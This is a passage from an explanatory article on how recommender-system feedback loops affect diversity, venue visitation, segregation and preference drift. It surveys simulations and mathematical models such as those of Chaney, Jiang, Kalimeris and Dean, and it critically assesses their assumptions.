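A penalty can restore the correct order, and in this example any value above 0.1 is enough. With $d=1$ the better video settles at 1.33 and the other at 0.83. An engineer could also estimate $b$ separately for each video from two updates and rank by $s$ alone, if the measurements were precise enough and the videos' appeal didn't change. But engineers usually choose a penalty by comparing prediction errors on logged data, which here would lead them to use none. With $d=0$ the predictions settle at 5 for the weaker video and 4 for the better one and match actual watch times perfectly, whereas with $d=1$ both predictions are half the actual watch times.

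## What does the loop do when people's tastes stay the same?

The watch-time model followed each video's score separately. On a real platform, thousands of items compete for a few places on the screen, and one person's clicks affect what other people see. Researchers study such systems mainly by simulation. They write a rule for how people choose, connect it to a recommendation algorithm and run the two together. If the simulated people's tastes never change, any drift in their behaviour must have another source, and comparing runs can show how much comes from the loop.

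### How recommendations distort the evidence

A recommender uses a person's earlier clicks to decide how prominently to display an item, and that prominence affects the next click. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, call the resulting problem algorithmic confounding. A confounder influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, which makes it hard to tell how much the cause contributes to the effect. Here the confounder is taste. Someone who likes jazz gets jazz recommendations because of past clicks, but would choose some jazz even without the recommendations. When this person clicks a recommended jazz album, the log doesn't show whether the recommendation made any difference. An engineer who fits a model to the clicks alone attributes them entirely to taste.

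The same distortion affects tests of recommendation models. If a platform recommends by popularity, its records fill up with popular items, and a popularity-based model will predict those records well. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a research website whose public records many researchers use to compare algorithms. The site recommends films by collaborative filtering, so its records probably favour collaborative filtering over rival methods. They didn't measure this advantage, but it follows from how offline evaluation works, since a model scores well by predicting choices that a similar model helped to cause.

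### A hundred users with fixed tastes

To see what happens over many turns of the loop, Chaney and colleagues built a simulation that much later work cites as a starting point. It has 100 users, and every item has a fixed value to each of them. Ten new items arrive in each round, and every user picks one item that they have not consumed before. The user picks the item with the highest value of

$$n_i^{-0.8}\,P_i,$$

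where $n_i$ is the item's position in the list and $P_i$ is the value the user can foresee, on average 98% of the true value. An item in second place must therefore promise 1.74 times as much as the top item to win the choice, and an item in tenth place 6.3 times as much. Because users foresee value almost perfectly, nearly all their mistakes come from the order of the list.

The team compared six ways of ordering it. Four are ordinary algorithms: ranking by popularity, matching items' tags to a user's interests (content filtering), following the choices of a user's friends (social filtering) and matrix factorisation. The other two are benchmarks: a random order and an ideal order that ranks items by their true value to each user. In one set of runs, the team trained each algorithm once, after 50 rounds, and watched for another 50. In the other, the team trained each algorithm after ten rounds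 and retrained it in each of the remaining 90.

The team mainly measured how alike people's choices became. They paired each user with the user whom the system considered most similar, and divided the number of items that both had consumed by the number that at least one of them had, a ratio called the Jaccard index. If two users have each consumed 20 items and share ten of them, the index is 10/30, or one third. People with similar tastes should often choose the same things, so the team subtracted the overlap that the same users had under the ideal order.

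When the algorithms were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal order and then drifted back. With constant retraining, all four ordinary algorithms raised the overlap above the ideal level, and it kept growing without a matching gain in value to users. Randomly chosen pairs of users also became more alike, most under popularity ranking and least under content filtering. The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of retraining, because the retrained algorithms started from ten rounds of earlier data and those trained once started from fifty.

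The users who lost the most value relative to the ideal order tended to be those whose choices had converged most with their nearest neighbour's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may suffer most, because a model that summarises everyone in a few numbers describes them badly. The link between convergence and loss is a correlation across users, and a poor description of someone's tastes could cause both.

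The team also measured how evenly consumption was spread across items, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are consumed equally and approaches 1 when a single item gets all the consumption. Matrix factorisation and content filtering made users about equally alike, but matrix factorisation left consumption less evenly spread across items. Convergence between neighbours is therefore a separate effect from concentration on a few hits, because small groups can each converge on different items and leave total consumption fairly even.

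### Do people's choices broaden or narrow?

Later simulations separate individual diversity (how varied one person's consumption is) from collective diversity (how evenly a population's consumption is spread over items). The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose ten people each go to a different café and no other. A recommender then persuades all ten to split their visits between the same two of those cafés. Each person now goes to two cafés instead of one, but the other eight cafés lose all their customers. Researchers call this pattern the diversity paradox.

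In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated online shopping, starting from the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. They ran the loop for two simulated years, retraining the recommender every month. Each purchase followed the recommender with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise came from a model of the customer's independent choices. On average, each person's purchases were more even with full adoption than with no adoption, as the average Gini coefficient of individual purchases was between 11% and 35% lower, depending on the algorithm.

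Across the population, demand became more concentrated under every algorithm except NeuMF, a neural network that was also the most accurate. LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between users and items, recommended only the 20 most popular product categories. It reduced collective diversity by 28% and more than doubled the average overlap between customers' purchases. The recommendations barely changed the purchases of the 10% of customers who bought least, perhaps because the models had too little data about them.

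*The urban impact of AI* (Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo, 2026) found a similar pattern in visits to places in New York. Full adoption of the most extreme algorithm tested cut the average individual Gini from about 0.2 to 0.09 and raised the collective Gini by about 47%. Individuals spread their visits more evenly, but largely by going to places that were already popular.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), much the same team as in the shopping study, then questioned the individual half of the paradox in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*. They ran eight algorithms on Amazon purchases and on listening records from the music service Last.fm. When they compared the final states of runs with different adoption rates, higher adoption again generally went with more even individual consumption, slightly for shopping and strongly for music. But within each run, where the adoption rate was fixed,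 individual consumption became steadily less even over time. They concluded that the gain in individual diversity was illusory.

The two results are compatible. The first compares parallel worlds at the same date, one where people often follow recommendations and one where they rarely do, while the second compares a single world with its own past. Suppose the individual Gini starts at 0.30 in a world without recommendations and at 0.20 in a world where everybody follows them, and rises by 0.10 in both over two years. The followers' consumption is then more even than the others' (0.30 against 0.40), but less even than it was at the start (0.20).

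"Illusory" is therefore too strong. The decline over time occurs at every adoption rate the team tested, including zero, so the recommender cannot be its only cause. The rule for independent choices probably contributes, because it draws 40% of a person's options from what that person has consumed most and another 40% from what is most popular overall. The difference between the parallel worlds is a better estimate of the effect of following recommendations than the decline over time.

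The measure may account for more of the decline. Both shopping simulations calculate a person's Gini only over the products that person has already bought, so it measures how evenly purchases are spread across those products, not how many products there are. A shopper who has bought coffee and soap three times each scores 0, the most diverse score possible. Another who has bought coffee four times, tea once and soap once scores 0.33, despite having tried more products.

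The score can also rise over time when habits don't change. Take someone who buys coffee every month along with one product they have never bought before. After $k$ months the history holds $k$ purchases of coffee and one each of $k$ other products, which gives a Gini of

$$\frac{k-1}{2(k+1)}.$$

This measure is 0 after one month, 0.42 after a year and 0.46 after two. By that standard, the shopper has become much less diverse, even though they try something new every month. If the simulated histories accumulate in this way, part of the reported decline in diversity comes from how the measure is calculated. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, nobody consumes anything twice, so the measure would always be 0 for everyone.

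The evidence for collective concentration is firmer because it appears in both kinds of comparison on the Amazon data. Under one algorithm, SpectralCF, the collective Gini rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In a sample of products from that simulation, raising adoption from 20% to 80% increased purchases of coffee, the most popular item, by 36% and reduced purchases of electrical outlets by 86%. The effect was much milder for music, where the top tracks gained plays mostly from people who already listened to them. ItemKNN, a simple method that recommends items similar to those a person has already chosen, instead increased both individual and collective diversity on the music data.

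### Where a city's residents eat

Unlike a streamed song, a restaurant has limited room, and its guests meet one another. Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, included both features in a simulation of Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. They used GPS records from late 2016 and early 2017 to simulate 4,000 residents in each metropolitan area (8,000 in Chicago), with equal numbers from each quarter of the income distribution. The records contain no personal incomes, so the simulation gives each resident the income group of their home neighbourhood.

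The simulated residents keep the dates and durations of their real trips, and the recommender affects only where they eat. For each food trip, it lists up to 20 venues that are within a realistic distance and still have capacity. A venue's weekly capacity is one and a half times its observed visits for that week. The resident picks one venue from the list, with higher-scoring venues more likely. At the end of each week, the recommender retrains on the residents' last four months of visits, including the visits it caused. The six-month schedule repeats for about three years. In a control version, the recommender trains only once, on the real visits, so comparing the two versions isolates the effect of retraining.

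Weng and colleagues counted a venue as unvisited if no simulated resident had gone there in the previous three months. Under the four main algorithms, between 21% and 71% of venues were unvisited by the end, compared with 5% to 30% in the control. Retraining accounted for 55% to 75% of the unvisited venues in every combination of city and algorithm. In Boston, for example, an algorithm that learns from people with similar visits left 61.8% of venues unvisited with retraining and 19.3% without, so retraining accounted for 69% of the unvisited venues.

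The loss builds up because a venue with no visits for four months drops out of the training data, and the system stops recommending it. Hardt's result that quality wins in the end does not cover this case, because it assumes that every kind of item keeps some chance of appearing. Venues in quiet neighbourhoods are most at risk because they start with few visits. Venues in poorer areas were also slightly more likely to lose all their simulated visitors.

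An unvisited venue in this study may still be open, because the simulated residents are a small sample and the real visits of 65,000 to 291,000 other people in each area continue in the background. But the small sample does not explain the loss. When the team had simulated Boston residents choose at random among the venues within reach, only 3% went unvisited.

The other outcome was income segregation, meaning how unevenly the people someone encounters at venues are divided among the four income groups. If $\tau_{iq}$ is the share of person $i$'s exposure that comes from income group $q$, the measure is

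$$S_i=\frac{2}{3}\sum_{q=1}^{4}\left|\tau_{iq}-\frac14\right|.$$

The score is 0 for someone who meets all four groups equally and 1 for someone who meets only one. Someone with 40% of their exposure to one group and 20% to each of the others scores 0.2. The average for real visits in Boston was 0.291.

The table gives the Boston results. Offline accuracy is a score between 0 and 1 for how high the algorithm ranks the venue a person actually visited. The last column concerns a re-ranking the team tested as a remedy.

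| Algorithm | Ranks venues by | Offline accuracy | Segregation | Unvisited, trained once | Unvisited, retrained weekly | Change in unvisited share after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | the person's own past visits | 0.322 | 0.353 | 15.1% | 45.8% | −58% |
| ItemKNN | similarity to venues the person has visited | 0.308 | 0.283 | 5.1% | 21.0% | −54% |
| UserKNN | the visits of similar people | 0.271 | 0.225 | 19.3% | 61.8% | −75% |
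| Markov | where everyone tends to go next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 12.0% | 47.1% | −73% |

In all four cities, the most accurate algorithm, UR-POI, also segregated residents the most. It left them 15% to 21% more segregated than they were in their real visits, and retraining caused about three quarters of that increase. UR-POI is accurate because people often return to familiar places, and its recommendations then keep them returning there. The poorest quarter of residents were already the most segregated, and in Boston their segregation score rose from 0.360 to 0.413.

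Residents were less segregated under UserKNN and Markov than in reality, because these algorithms send people from different income groups to the same venues. But this also concentrates visits, and UserKNN left the most venues unvisited in every city. A planner who cared only about social mixing would therefore choose a different algorithm from one who cared only about small restaurants. Still, replacing UR-POI with ItemKNN improved both outcomes in every city and reduced offline accuracy by only 4% to 5%.

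The remedy that Weng and colleagues tested, which they call tail-boost, works on top of an existing algorithm. It gives each candidate venue a new score,

$$s' = (1-\lambda)\,\hat{s}+\lambda\,\hat{u}, \qquad u=\frac{1}{\log(2+n)},$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the algorithm's own score, $n$ is the number of residents who visited the venue in the last four months and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The hats mean that both parts are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A venue with few recent visitors has a high $u$ and so moves up the list.

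The team tried this only in Boston and chose for each algorithm the strongest adjustment that reduced offline accuracy by no more than 15%. The share of unvisited venues fell by 54% to 75%. Segregation fell by 4% to 14% under three of the algorithms and rose by 1% under Markov. With UR-POI, residents were still 13% more segregated than in reality, down from 21%. These figures come from one run per algorithm, although repeated runs at fixed strengths also showed large reductions in unvisited venues.

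A more personal remedy achieved much less. It matched the share of less popular venues in each resident's list to the share in that person's own history, and changed the number of unvisited venues by between −9% and +1%. Most people's histories contain few unpopular venues, so the matched lists do too, whereas tail-boost promotes the same neglected venues to everybody.

Tail-boost would fail an offline evaluation, because the evaluation measures the lost accuracy but none of the benefits. The benefits appear only after people have followed the new recommendations and the system has retrained on their visits.

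### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer systems generate recommendations the way a language model generates text. They give each item a code whose parts run from a broad family of products down to a specific one, and they generate the next item's code one part at a time. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two such systems with two conventional ones over 15 rounds of retraining. Language models played the users. Each received a profile based on a real Amazon customer's history and chose one of five recommended products in every round. The profiles were updated every five rounds, so tastes were not strictly fixed.

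The generative systems generally kept people's recommendations more varied and more distinct. For office products, the average overlap between two users' lists ended at 0.064 under OneRec, which is built on a large language model, and at 0.223 under the conventional system SASRec. But exposure became more concentrated on popular items under all four systems.

The generative systems also came to rely on a narrower range of codes. In TIGER, the smaller of the two, the ten most common opening codes accounted for 27% of office-product recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last. The remaining variety was mostly within a shrinking set of product families. Larger models narrowed less. After 15 rounds on the toy catalogue, a version of OneRec with three billion parameters still used 233 of the 256 possible codes at the most detailed level, while a version with half a billion used 70.

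Language models can also add false information to the loop. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) studied systems in which a language model writes user profiles, generates extra training examples or makes the recommendations itself. On a standard set of film ratings, the model that wrote profiles got people's occupations wrong 93% of the time, often listing "film critic", which is not an occupation in the data. Over five rounds of retraining, these errors persisted and the bias towards popular items generally grew. The model that made recommendations also produced titles that don't exist, in 4% to 13% of cases depending on the dataset.

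In that last system, the internal representations of users split into two groups, and the distance between the groups' centres grew from 3.73 to 9.29. The groups did not differ noticeably in the genres their members had watched or in the popularity of the items recommended to them. LightGCN showed little or no such separation under the same procedure. Park and colleagues suspect that the language model was responding to its own earlier recommendations. For 86% to 92% of users, the most heavily weighted item in their history was one the model had recommended.

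That figure is less striking than it looks. The main experiment assumes that people consume everything the system recommends, so the newest part of every history contains only recommended items. A model that just gave more weight to recent items would produce a similar result. When Park and colleagues replaced half of the new items with things people had really consumed, the share fell to between 45% and 65%, roughly what we would expect from such a model.

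The real behaviour did also help the system find films that people went on to watch. Its ability to do this fell by up to 6% over the five rounds with recommended items alone, but rose by 24% with half real behaviour. *LLM Biases* (2026) reaches a related conclusion using a mathematical model of shops where AI agents choose on customers' behalf. In that model, the long-run diversity of recommendations depends on how much of the training data reflects customers' own preferences rather than choices they delegated to agents.

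### What a simulation can establish

Researchers can simulate the same population twice, with and without retraining, and attribute the difference to the loop. Mauro and colleagues point out that only the companies that run the platforms can observe the entire cycle, so outsiders have few alternatives to simulation. The control in the four-city study is strong evidence that retraining can cause harm that a test of the original algorithm would miss.

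The size of the harm is much less certain, because it depends on rules that the researchers chose. In the main four-city runs, every resident followed the recommendations on every food trip. When Weng and colleagues lowered the adoption rate in Boston, fewer venues went unvisited, but the algorithms still ranked in the same order by segregation. Yang and colleagues did not check their simulated shoppers against real ones and ran each configuration only once, so they present their results as comparisons between models rather than estimates of what happens on a real site.

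Even comparisons between algorithms may not carry over to a new setting. LightGCN concentrated demand more than any other algorithm in the 2025 shopping simulation. In New York it spread visits slightly more evenly, except at full adoption. In Boston, where Weng and colleagues ran it as an extra reference, it left 17.8% of venues unvisited, fewer than any of the four main algorithms. The diversity paradox may not carry over either, since a randomised trial on Spotify found the reverse pattern.

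## What happens if the content shown changes what people want?

In most of these simulations people's tastes stayed fixed, so the loop could change only what they saw and chose. Other models allow tastes to change too, usually by assuming that people come to like things more when they enjoy them and less when they pass them over. A recommender that shows people what they like then strengthens the preferences it is meant to measure. Several teams have shown mathematically that interests can keep moving towards extremes under this assumption. There is much less evidence on whether real tastes behave this way.

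### Interest that grows with each click

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied a simple version at DeepMind. A number $\mu_t(a)$ represents a person's interest in item $a$ at step $t$, where an "item" can also be a whole category, such as horror films. When the system shows the item, the person clicks with probability

$$\phi(\mu)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu}},$$

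which is 50% at an interest of 0, 73% at 1 and 95% at 3. The response then changes the interest:

$$\mu_{t+1}(a)-\mu_t(a)=\begin{cases}+\delta(a) & \text{if the person clicks}\\ -\delta(a) & \text{if the person ignores the item.}\end{cases}$$

Interest in items that the system doesn't show stays the same.

Jiang and colleagues call this process degenerate if interests move arbitrarily far from where they started. Under weak degeneracy, the distance from the starting point exceeds any limit at some time, but it may shrink again:

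$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\|\mu_t-\mu_0\|=\infty.$$

Under strong degeneracy, the distance exceeds any limit and eventually stays above it:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\|\mu_t-\mu_0\|=\infty.$$

Both definitions require this to happen with probability 1. The team proved sufficient conditions for the case where the system repeatedly shows a single item.

- Weak degeneracy follows, given a continuity condition, if there is some level $\mu^\circ$ at or above which interest always has a chance of rising, and at or below which it always has a chance of falling. In symbols, $P(\mu_{t+1}>\mu_t \mid \mu_t=\mu)>0$ for all $\mu\ge\mu^\circ$, and $P(\mu_{t+1}<\mu_t \mid \mu_t=\mu)>0$ for all $\mu\le\mu^\circ$.
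- Strong degeneracy follows if, in addition, no single step is larger than some constant, and the average step points outwards at both extremes. For some $\varepsilon>0$, $\mathbb{E}[\mu_{t+1}-\mu_t \mid \mu_t=\mu]$ is above $\varepsilon$ when $\mu$ is large enough and below $-\varepsilon$ when $\mu$ is low enough.

Only strong degeneracy describes a real runaway, because weak degeneracy is a poor guide to what happens in a human lifetime. If a person tires of an item after clicking on it and warms to it after ignoring it, $\delta$ is negative. Whenever interest is above zero, a click is more likely than not, so interest tends to fall back. The item still meets the weak condition, because a long enough run of luck will occur given unlimited time. But with steps of 0.005, interest would spend almost all its time within 0.2 of zero and in practice never reach 1.

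### Faster drift from better models

The team then simulated one person and 100 items. At each of 5,000 steps, a recommender showed five items and the person clicked on some, all or none of them. Starting interests ranged from −1 to 1, and $\delta$ ranged from −0.01 to 0.01. Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item runs to an extreme, but this is true only of the roughly half with a positive $\delta$. They measured the speed of drift as $\|\mu_t-\mu_0\|/t$ and averaged it over 30 runs. From fastest to slowest, the five recommenders were:

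1. the optimal oracle, which knows every $\delta$ and shows the five items with the highest;
2. the oracle, which knows the person's current interests exactly and shows the five highest;
3. Thompson sampling, which draws a random but plausible click rate for each item, given its record so far, and shows the items with the highest draws;
4. UCB (upper confidence bound), which adds a bonus to the scores of items it has rarely shown;
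5. random selection.

Under every recommender except random selection, both the recommendations and the person's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. Jiang and colleagues call one recommender the "optimal oracle" because they take it to maximise clicks in the long run. This raises the question of whether a system gains by changing its users. The optimal oracle also keeps showing some items that the person dislikes at first and comes to dislike more.

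The oracle caused faster drift than the two algorithms that had to learn from clicks, so in this model greater accuracy speeds the drift. This happens because people click more on what they already like. On average, showing an item changes interest in it by $\delta(2\phi(\mu)-1)$, which is $0.90\delta$ for an item with an interest of 3 and $0.05\delta$ for one with an interest of 0.1. Interest in the item shown therefore grows 18 times as fast when a recommender reliably finds the favourite as when it shows the item the person barely likes.

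Random exploration can also speed up the drift. When the team added a little noise to the oracle's scores, interests moved faster than they did without it. Suppose a person has an interest of 1 in item A and 0.8 in item B, but each click adds 0.002 to A and 0.01 to B. Without noise, the oracle keeps showing A, so interest in B never grows. With some noise, B appears now and then and eventually overtakes A, after which interest climbs up to five times as fast. Past a certain level, more noise slows the drift because the favourites are shown less often. Even purely random selection does not stop it, since the person will still see at least one item in a fixed catalogue again and again. To protect against drift, Jiang and colleagues prefer continuous exploration combined with a catalogue that grows at least in proportion to time, so that no item has to keep reappearing indefinitely.

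### When the person exaggerates the model's estimate

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a study from Harvard and Facebook, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) criticised this model for leaving out how recommenders work. They objected that it has no systematic rule for choosing items and assumes that the system shows each one infinitely often. They also objected that it treats items as independent, so a click on one horror film reveals nothing about the next, whereas collaborative filtering depends on such connections. The criticism about choosing items applies to the theorems but not to the simulation, which used five specific algorithms to choose them. The criticism about independence applies to both, and Jiang and colleagues list it as a limitation themselves.

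Kalimeris and colleagues used matrix factorisation instead, where a user's list of numbers $u$ and an item's list $x$ combine into a score $s=u^\top x$. The system predicts that the user will like the item with probability $\phi(s)$, the same S-shaped function as before, and shows high-scoring items more often. The user's real probability of liking the item is

$$\pi(x)=\phi(s)+\gamma\,\alpha(s)\,r(s), \qquad r(s)=K s\,e^{-s^2}.$$

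The drift function is $r$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how impressionable the user is. The constant $K\approx2.33$ keeps $r$ between −1 and 1. The factor $\alpha(s)$, which equals $1-\phi(s)$ for positive scores and $\phi(s)$ for negative ones, keeps the result a valid probability. With $\gamma=0.5$ and a score of 0.7, the model predicts a 67% chance of a like, but the real chance is 83%; with a score of −0.7, the predicted chance is 33% and the real chance is 17%. The drift fades for very high or low scores, on the reasoning that people with firm opinions are unlikely to change them much.

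After each response the system adjusts $u$ to reduce its prediction error. The average adjustment is zero at only one point, $u=0$, where the model predicts 50% for everything. (This assumes that the items vary in every dimension of the model.) From any other starting point, the average update is

$$u_{t+1}=u_t+\sum_x c_{t,x}\,(u_t^\top x)\,x, \qquad c_{t,x}>0.$$

The added sum lengthens $u$ at every step. Multiplying it by $u_t^\top$ gives $\sum_x c_{t,x}(u_t^\top x)^2$, which is positive, so the sum points partly in the direction $u$ already has. A longer vector generally means more extreme scores. If the items' features are uncorrelated, every nonzero score moves further from zero.

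The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends mostly on the assumption. The equation for $\pi$ defines a person's taste as an exaggeration of the recommender's current prediction, so nobody's taste can prove the recommender wrong. If the recommender starts with a mistaken prediction that someone likes horror films, then by definition that person does like them, and slightly more than predicted.

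The vector can grow at every step but do so very slowly. At a score of 3, with $\gamma=0.5$, the real and predicted probabilities differ by about 0.002 percentage points, so the system has almost nothing to correct. Kalimeris and colleagues call the rate of growth an open question.

They also simulated a catalogue of 100,000 items, of which between 0.1% and 1% stood for objectionable content, and gave the user an initial leaning towards that content. The chance that the system would show it kept rising, however rare it was, because ordinary items that resembled it led the system towards it. This concern was behind the team's trial on Facebook, in which they reduced some users' exposure to borderline videos.

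### High ratings from a recommender that knows very little

If tastes follow recommendations, high ratings are poor evidence that a recommender understands people. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, give a precise version of this point. They represent a person's preferences $p$ and each item $q$ as arrows of length 1, and liking is the cosine of the angle between them, from −1 to 1. After the person consumes an item, their preferences become

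$$p + \eta\,(p^\top q)\,q,$$

rescaled to length 1, where $\eta$ sets how impressionable the person is. An item they like pulls their preferences towards it, and an item they dislike pushes them away.

If the system shows the same item every time, each showing divides the tangent of the angle between the person's preferences and the item by $1+\eta$. Suppose $\eta=0.1$ and the person starts at 80 degrees from the item, a faint liking of 0.17. After 25 showings the angle is 28 degrees, and after 50 it is below 3 degrees, with a liking of almost 1. Somebody who starts at 100 degrees, with an equally faint dislike, moves toward the direction opposite the item.

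A recommender can therefore do well by finding any item that a person likes even slightly and repeating it forever. Its regret, the total shortfall from perfect ratings, stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. An engineer who saw those ratings would conclude that the model had learned the person's taste, although it had learned only whether the person liked or disliked one item.

This success makes people more alike. When there are fewer items than people, everyone whose preferences lie near the same item ends up with the same preferences, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

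In this model, a recommender can keep people's preferences where they began by showing a random mixture of items whose pulls cancel. Showing only the closest available item fails, because the person still drifts towards it. For instance, if one item is 20 degrees to the left of someone's preferences and another is 20 degrees to the right, showing each half the time keeps the average pull in the original direction. In general, preferences converge to the leading eigenvector of the average of $qq^\top$, where $q$ is the vector for the item shown, so the designer chooses proportions that make this eigenvector match the original preferences.

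The guarantee holds only if the catalogue is varied enough and people become less impressionable over time. The designer must also know people's original preferences, but every recommendation made to discover those preferences also changes them.

### What experiments on people have found

Most of the human experiments concern displayed predictions of people's ratings. In Cosley, Lam and colleagues' *Is seeing believing?* (2003), people tended to shift their ratings towards the displayed prediction, whether or not it was accurate, although they could also detect systems that manipulated predictions. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports three laboratory experiments, in two of which people rated television programmes immediately after watching them. The displayed rating acted as an anchor, so viewers rated the same programme higher when they saw a higher rating.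 The effect grew in proportion to how much the displayed rating was distorted, and it depended on how reliable viewers thought the system was.

The viewers' enjoyment may have changed less than these ratings did. A person who has just seen "4.5 stars" and must answer in stars may simply stay close to that number. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, found that using the same scale for the prediction and the rating causes only part of the bias. Graphical displays produced less bias than numbers, but no display removed it. Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game* describes one such comparison, where participants learned that "the system" expected them to love or hate a joke.

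In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (Cheung, Shih and colleagues, 2025), thirty people heard ten-second excerpts of music they had already judged, each after a cue that a recommender expected them to like or dislike it. On a nine-point scale, a "dislike" cue lowered ratings of songs they liked by 0.78, and a "like" cue raised ratings of songs they disliked by 0.55. The recommenders were right 80%, 50% or 20% of the time, and people quickly learned which to trust. After the researchers adjusted for differences between songs, a "dislike" cue lowered ratings more when it came from the most accurate recommender than from the least accurate one. Trust made no detectable difference to the effect of "like" cues.

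These experiments are good evidence that a recommendation affects how people judge an item in the moment. The runaway models depend on a different effect, in which seeing more jazz creates a lasting appetite for jazz. The experiments varied a message about an item rather than how much of a genre people encountered. They also collected ratings soon afterwards, so part of the effect could be gone by the next day.

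A test in *SimUSER* (2025) is closer in design but had no human participants. Fifty simulated users, played by language models, browsed a film service that recommended only action and horror. Their ratings rose over time for the genres they saw most often, especially after more than 20 pages. This shows that language models can imitate an exposure effect that psychologists had already described, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in people.

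*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reviewed models of how recommendations change preferences and found no agreement on the direction of change. In some models, preferences move towards recommended content, while in others they move away from it or people get bored. Researchers have mostly used these models to anticipate or control harm and seldom to measure what happens. In one exception cited in the review, Liu Leqi and coauthors (2023) tested the common assumption that a person's average response to an option stays fixed and found that it did not. This result does not by itself show that repeated exposure increases liking.

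People may also discover a taste without changing it. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) develops this idea in a mathematical model where people infer what they like from what they consume. Someone who starts choosing jazz after a month of recommendations may have liked it all along without knowing. How much people learn depends on how varied their exposure is. If every jazz track in the feed features a piano, a listener can't tell whether they like jazz or pianos, and more tracks of the same kind won't help.

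### Why hasn't everyone become an extremist?

Models in which interests only ever grow seem to overestimate radicalisation. Trilling (2024), in *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society*, notes that extrapolating from typical filter bubble and echo chamber models leads to full radicalisation within a short time. The technology has been in use for many years, yet most people have not been fully radicalised.

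Trilling argues that a reinforcing process can limit itself. People get bored, so a feed with too much sport loses clicks and the system shows less of it. In a news app experiment that Trilling cites, people stopped clicking on recommendations after the app had offered them too much similar content. Effects also level off, because the first article a person reads on an issue may change their mind much more than the fiftieth. Friends, other media and editors' decisions also keep influencing people from outside the loop.

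Levelling off is the weakest of these replies to Jiang and colleagues, because their model already allows for it. Interest can grow without limit in the model, but the probability of a click cannot exceed 100%, and it reaches 99.3% at an interest of 5. A person whose click probability has levelled off still has an extreme interest. Boredom and outside influences are stronger replies because they can make that interest less extreme.

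The fact that not everyone has been radicalised is also limited evidence against feedback loops changing what people want. An extreme interest in cooking videos would count as degeneracy in these models without radicalising anyone politically. Small lasting changes in many people, or large ones in a few, would also fit what we see. Trilling accepts that loops sometimes spin out of control, and cites research linking social media dynamics to the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar and the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. But he argues that such failures do not show how loops typically behave.

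### Runaway or recovery?

Hardt's watch-time model, in which repeated retraining brings predictions back towards a stable signal, appears to contradict the models of runaway taste. The difference comes down to one number. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues analyse a linear version of their model, where $c$ is a constant and $k$ is the strength of reinforcement:

$$\text{next interest} = c + (1+k)\times\text{current interest}.$$

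Without a penalty, Hardt's rule has the same form, with video quality in place of $c$ and the feedback strength in place of $1+k$. Either process settles if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, and generally grows without limit if it is above 1. In Hardt's first example the multiplier was 0.5, so old mistakes faded. When taste reinforces itself, all of the existing interest carries over and exposure adds more, so the multiplier is above 1. The person's original taste only sets the starting point, and nothing brings them back to it.

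Now suppose people do have a resting level of interest. Each showing raises current interest by 5%, and before the next showing, interest returns 10% of the way to the resting level. The multiplier is $1.05\times0.9=0.945$, and interest settles at about 1.8 times the resting level. The recommender has greatly changed what the person wants, but only up to a limit. If interest returns only 4% of the way each time, the multiplier is 1.008 and interest grows without limit. A small difference in how quickly interest fades can therefore decide which theory is right.

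Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by modifying Jiang and colleagues' model. Random fluctuations in interest do not prevent a runaway, because they cancel out on average. Occasional "restarts", when a person loses interest and begins again from a random level, do limit it. If a restart wipes out the old interest completely and happens with probability $q$ at each step, average interest stays below

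$$\bar\delta\left(\frac1q-1\right),$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average step. With steps averaging 0.005 and a 1% chance of a restart, the limit is about 0.5, which corresponds to a click probability of 62%. Without restarts, 5,000 showings could raise interest by about 25.

To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could randomly assign some people a month of extra jazz and then give everyone the same recommendations. They would periodically ask everyone to choose from an unranked menu, so that position on the page could not influence the choice. If the gap between the groups' choices closes, people have a resting taste. If it stays the same size, the change is permanent but does not reinforce itself. Only a gap that widens under identical recommendations would support a runaway.

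The recommendations need to be identical because a personalised feed would keep showing the first group more jazz, and the gap could then persist even among people whose tastes would otherwise recover. The researchers would also need to separate discovery from preference drift, since someone who has found out that they like jazz will probably keep choosing it. One way is to include people who already know the genre well. They have little left to discover, so a lasting change in their choices would suggest that their tastes had changed. Trilling recommends measuring fewer people much more often, because ordinary panel surveys have only a few waves, and a person and a feed can influence each other many times between waves.

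## Does the loop bring a population's opinions together or drive them apart?

People's opinions depend on their friends as well as on what a platform shows them, and the platform may already have influenced those friends. Some models that combine the two influences predict growing agreement, while others predict polarisation. The models differ mainly in how extreme the recommended content is and in whether the platform hides friends who disagree.

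### How friends influence one another

Many of these models build on one that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. An opinion is a number from 0 to 1, such as how strongly someone supports a smoking ban. Each person has a starting opinion and repeatedly adjusts to their friends:

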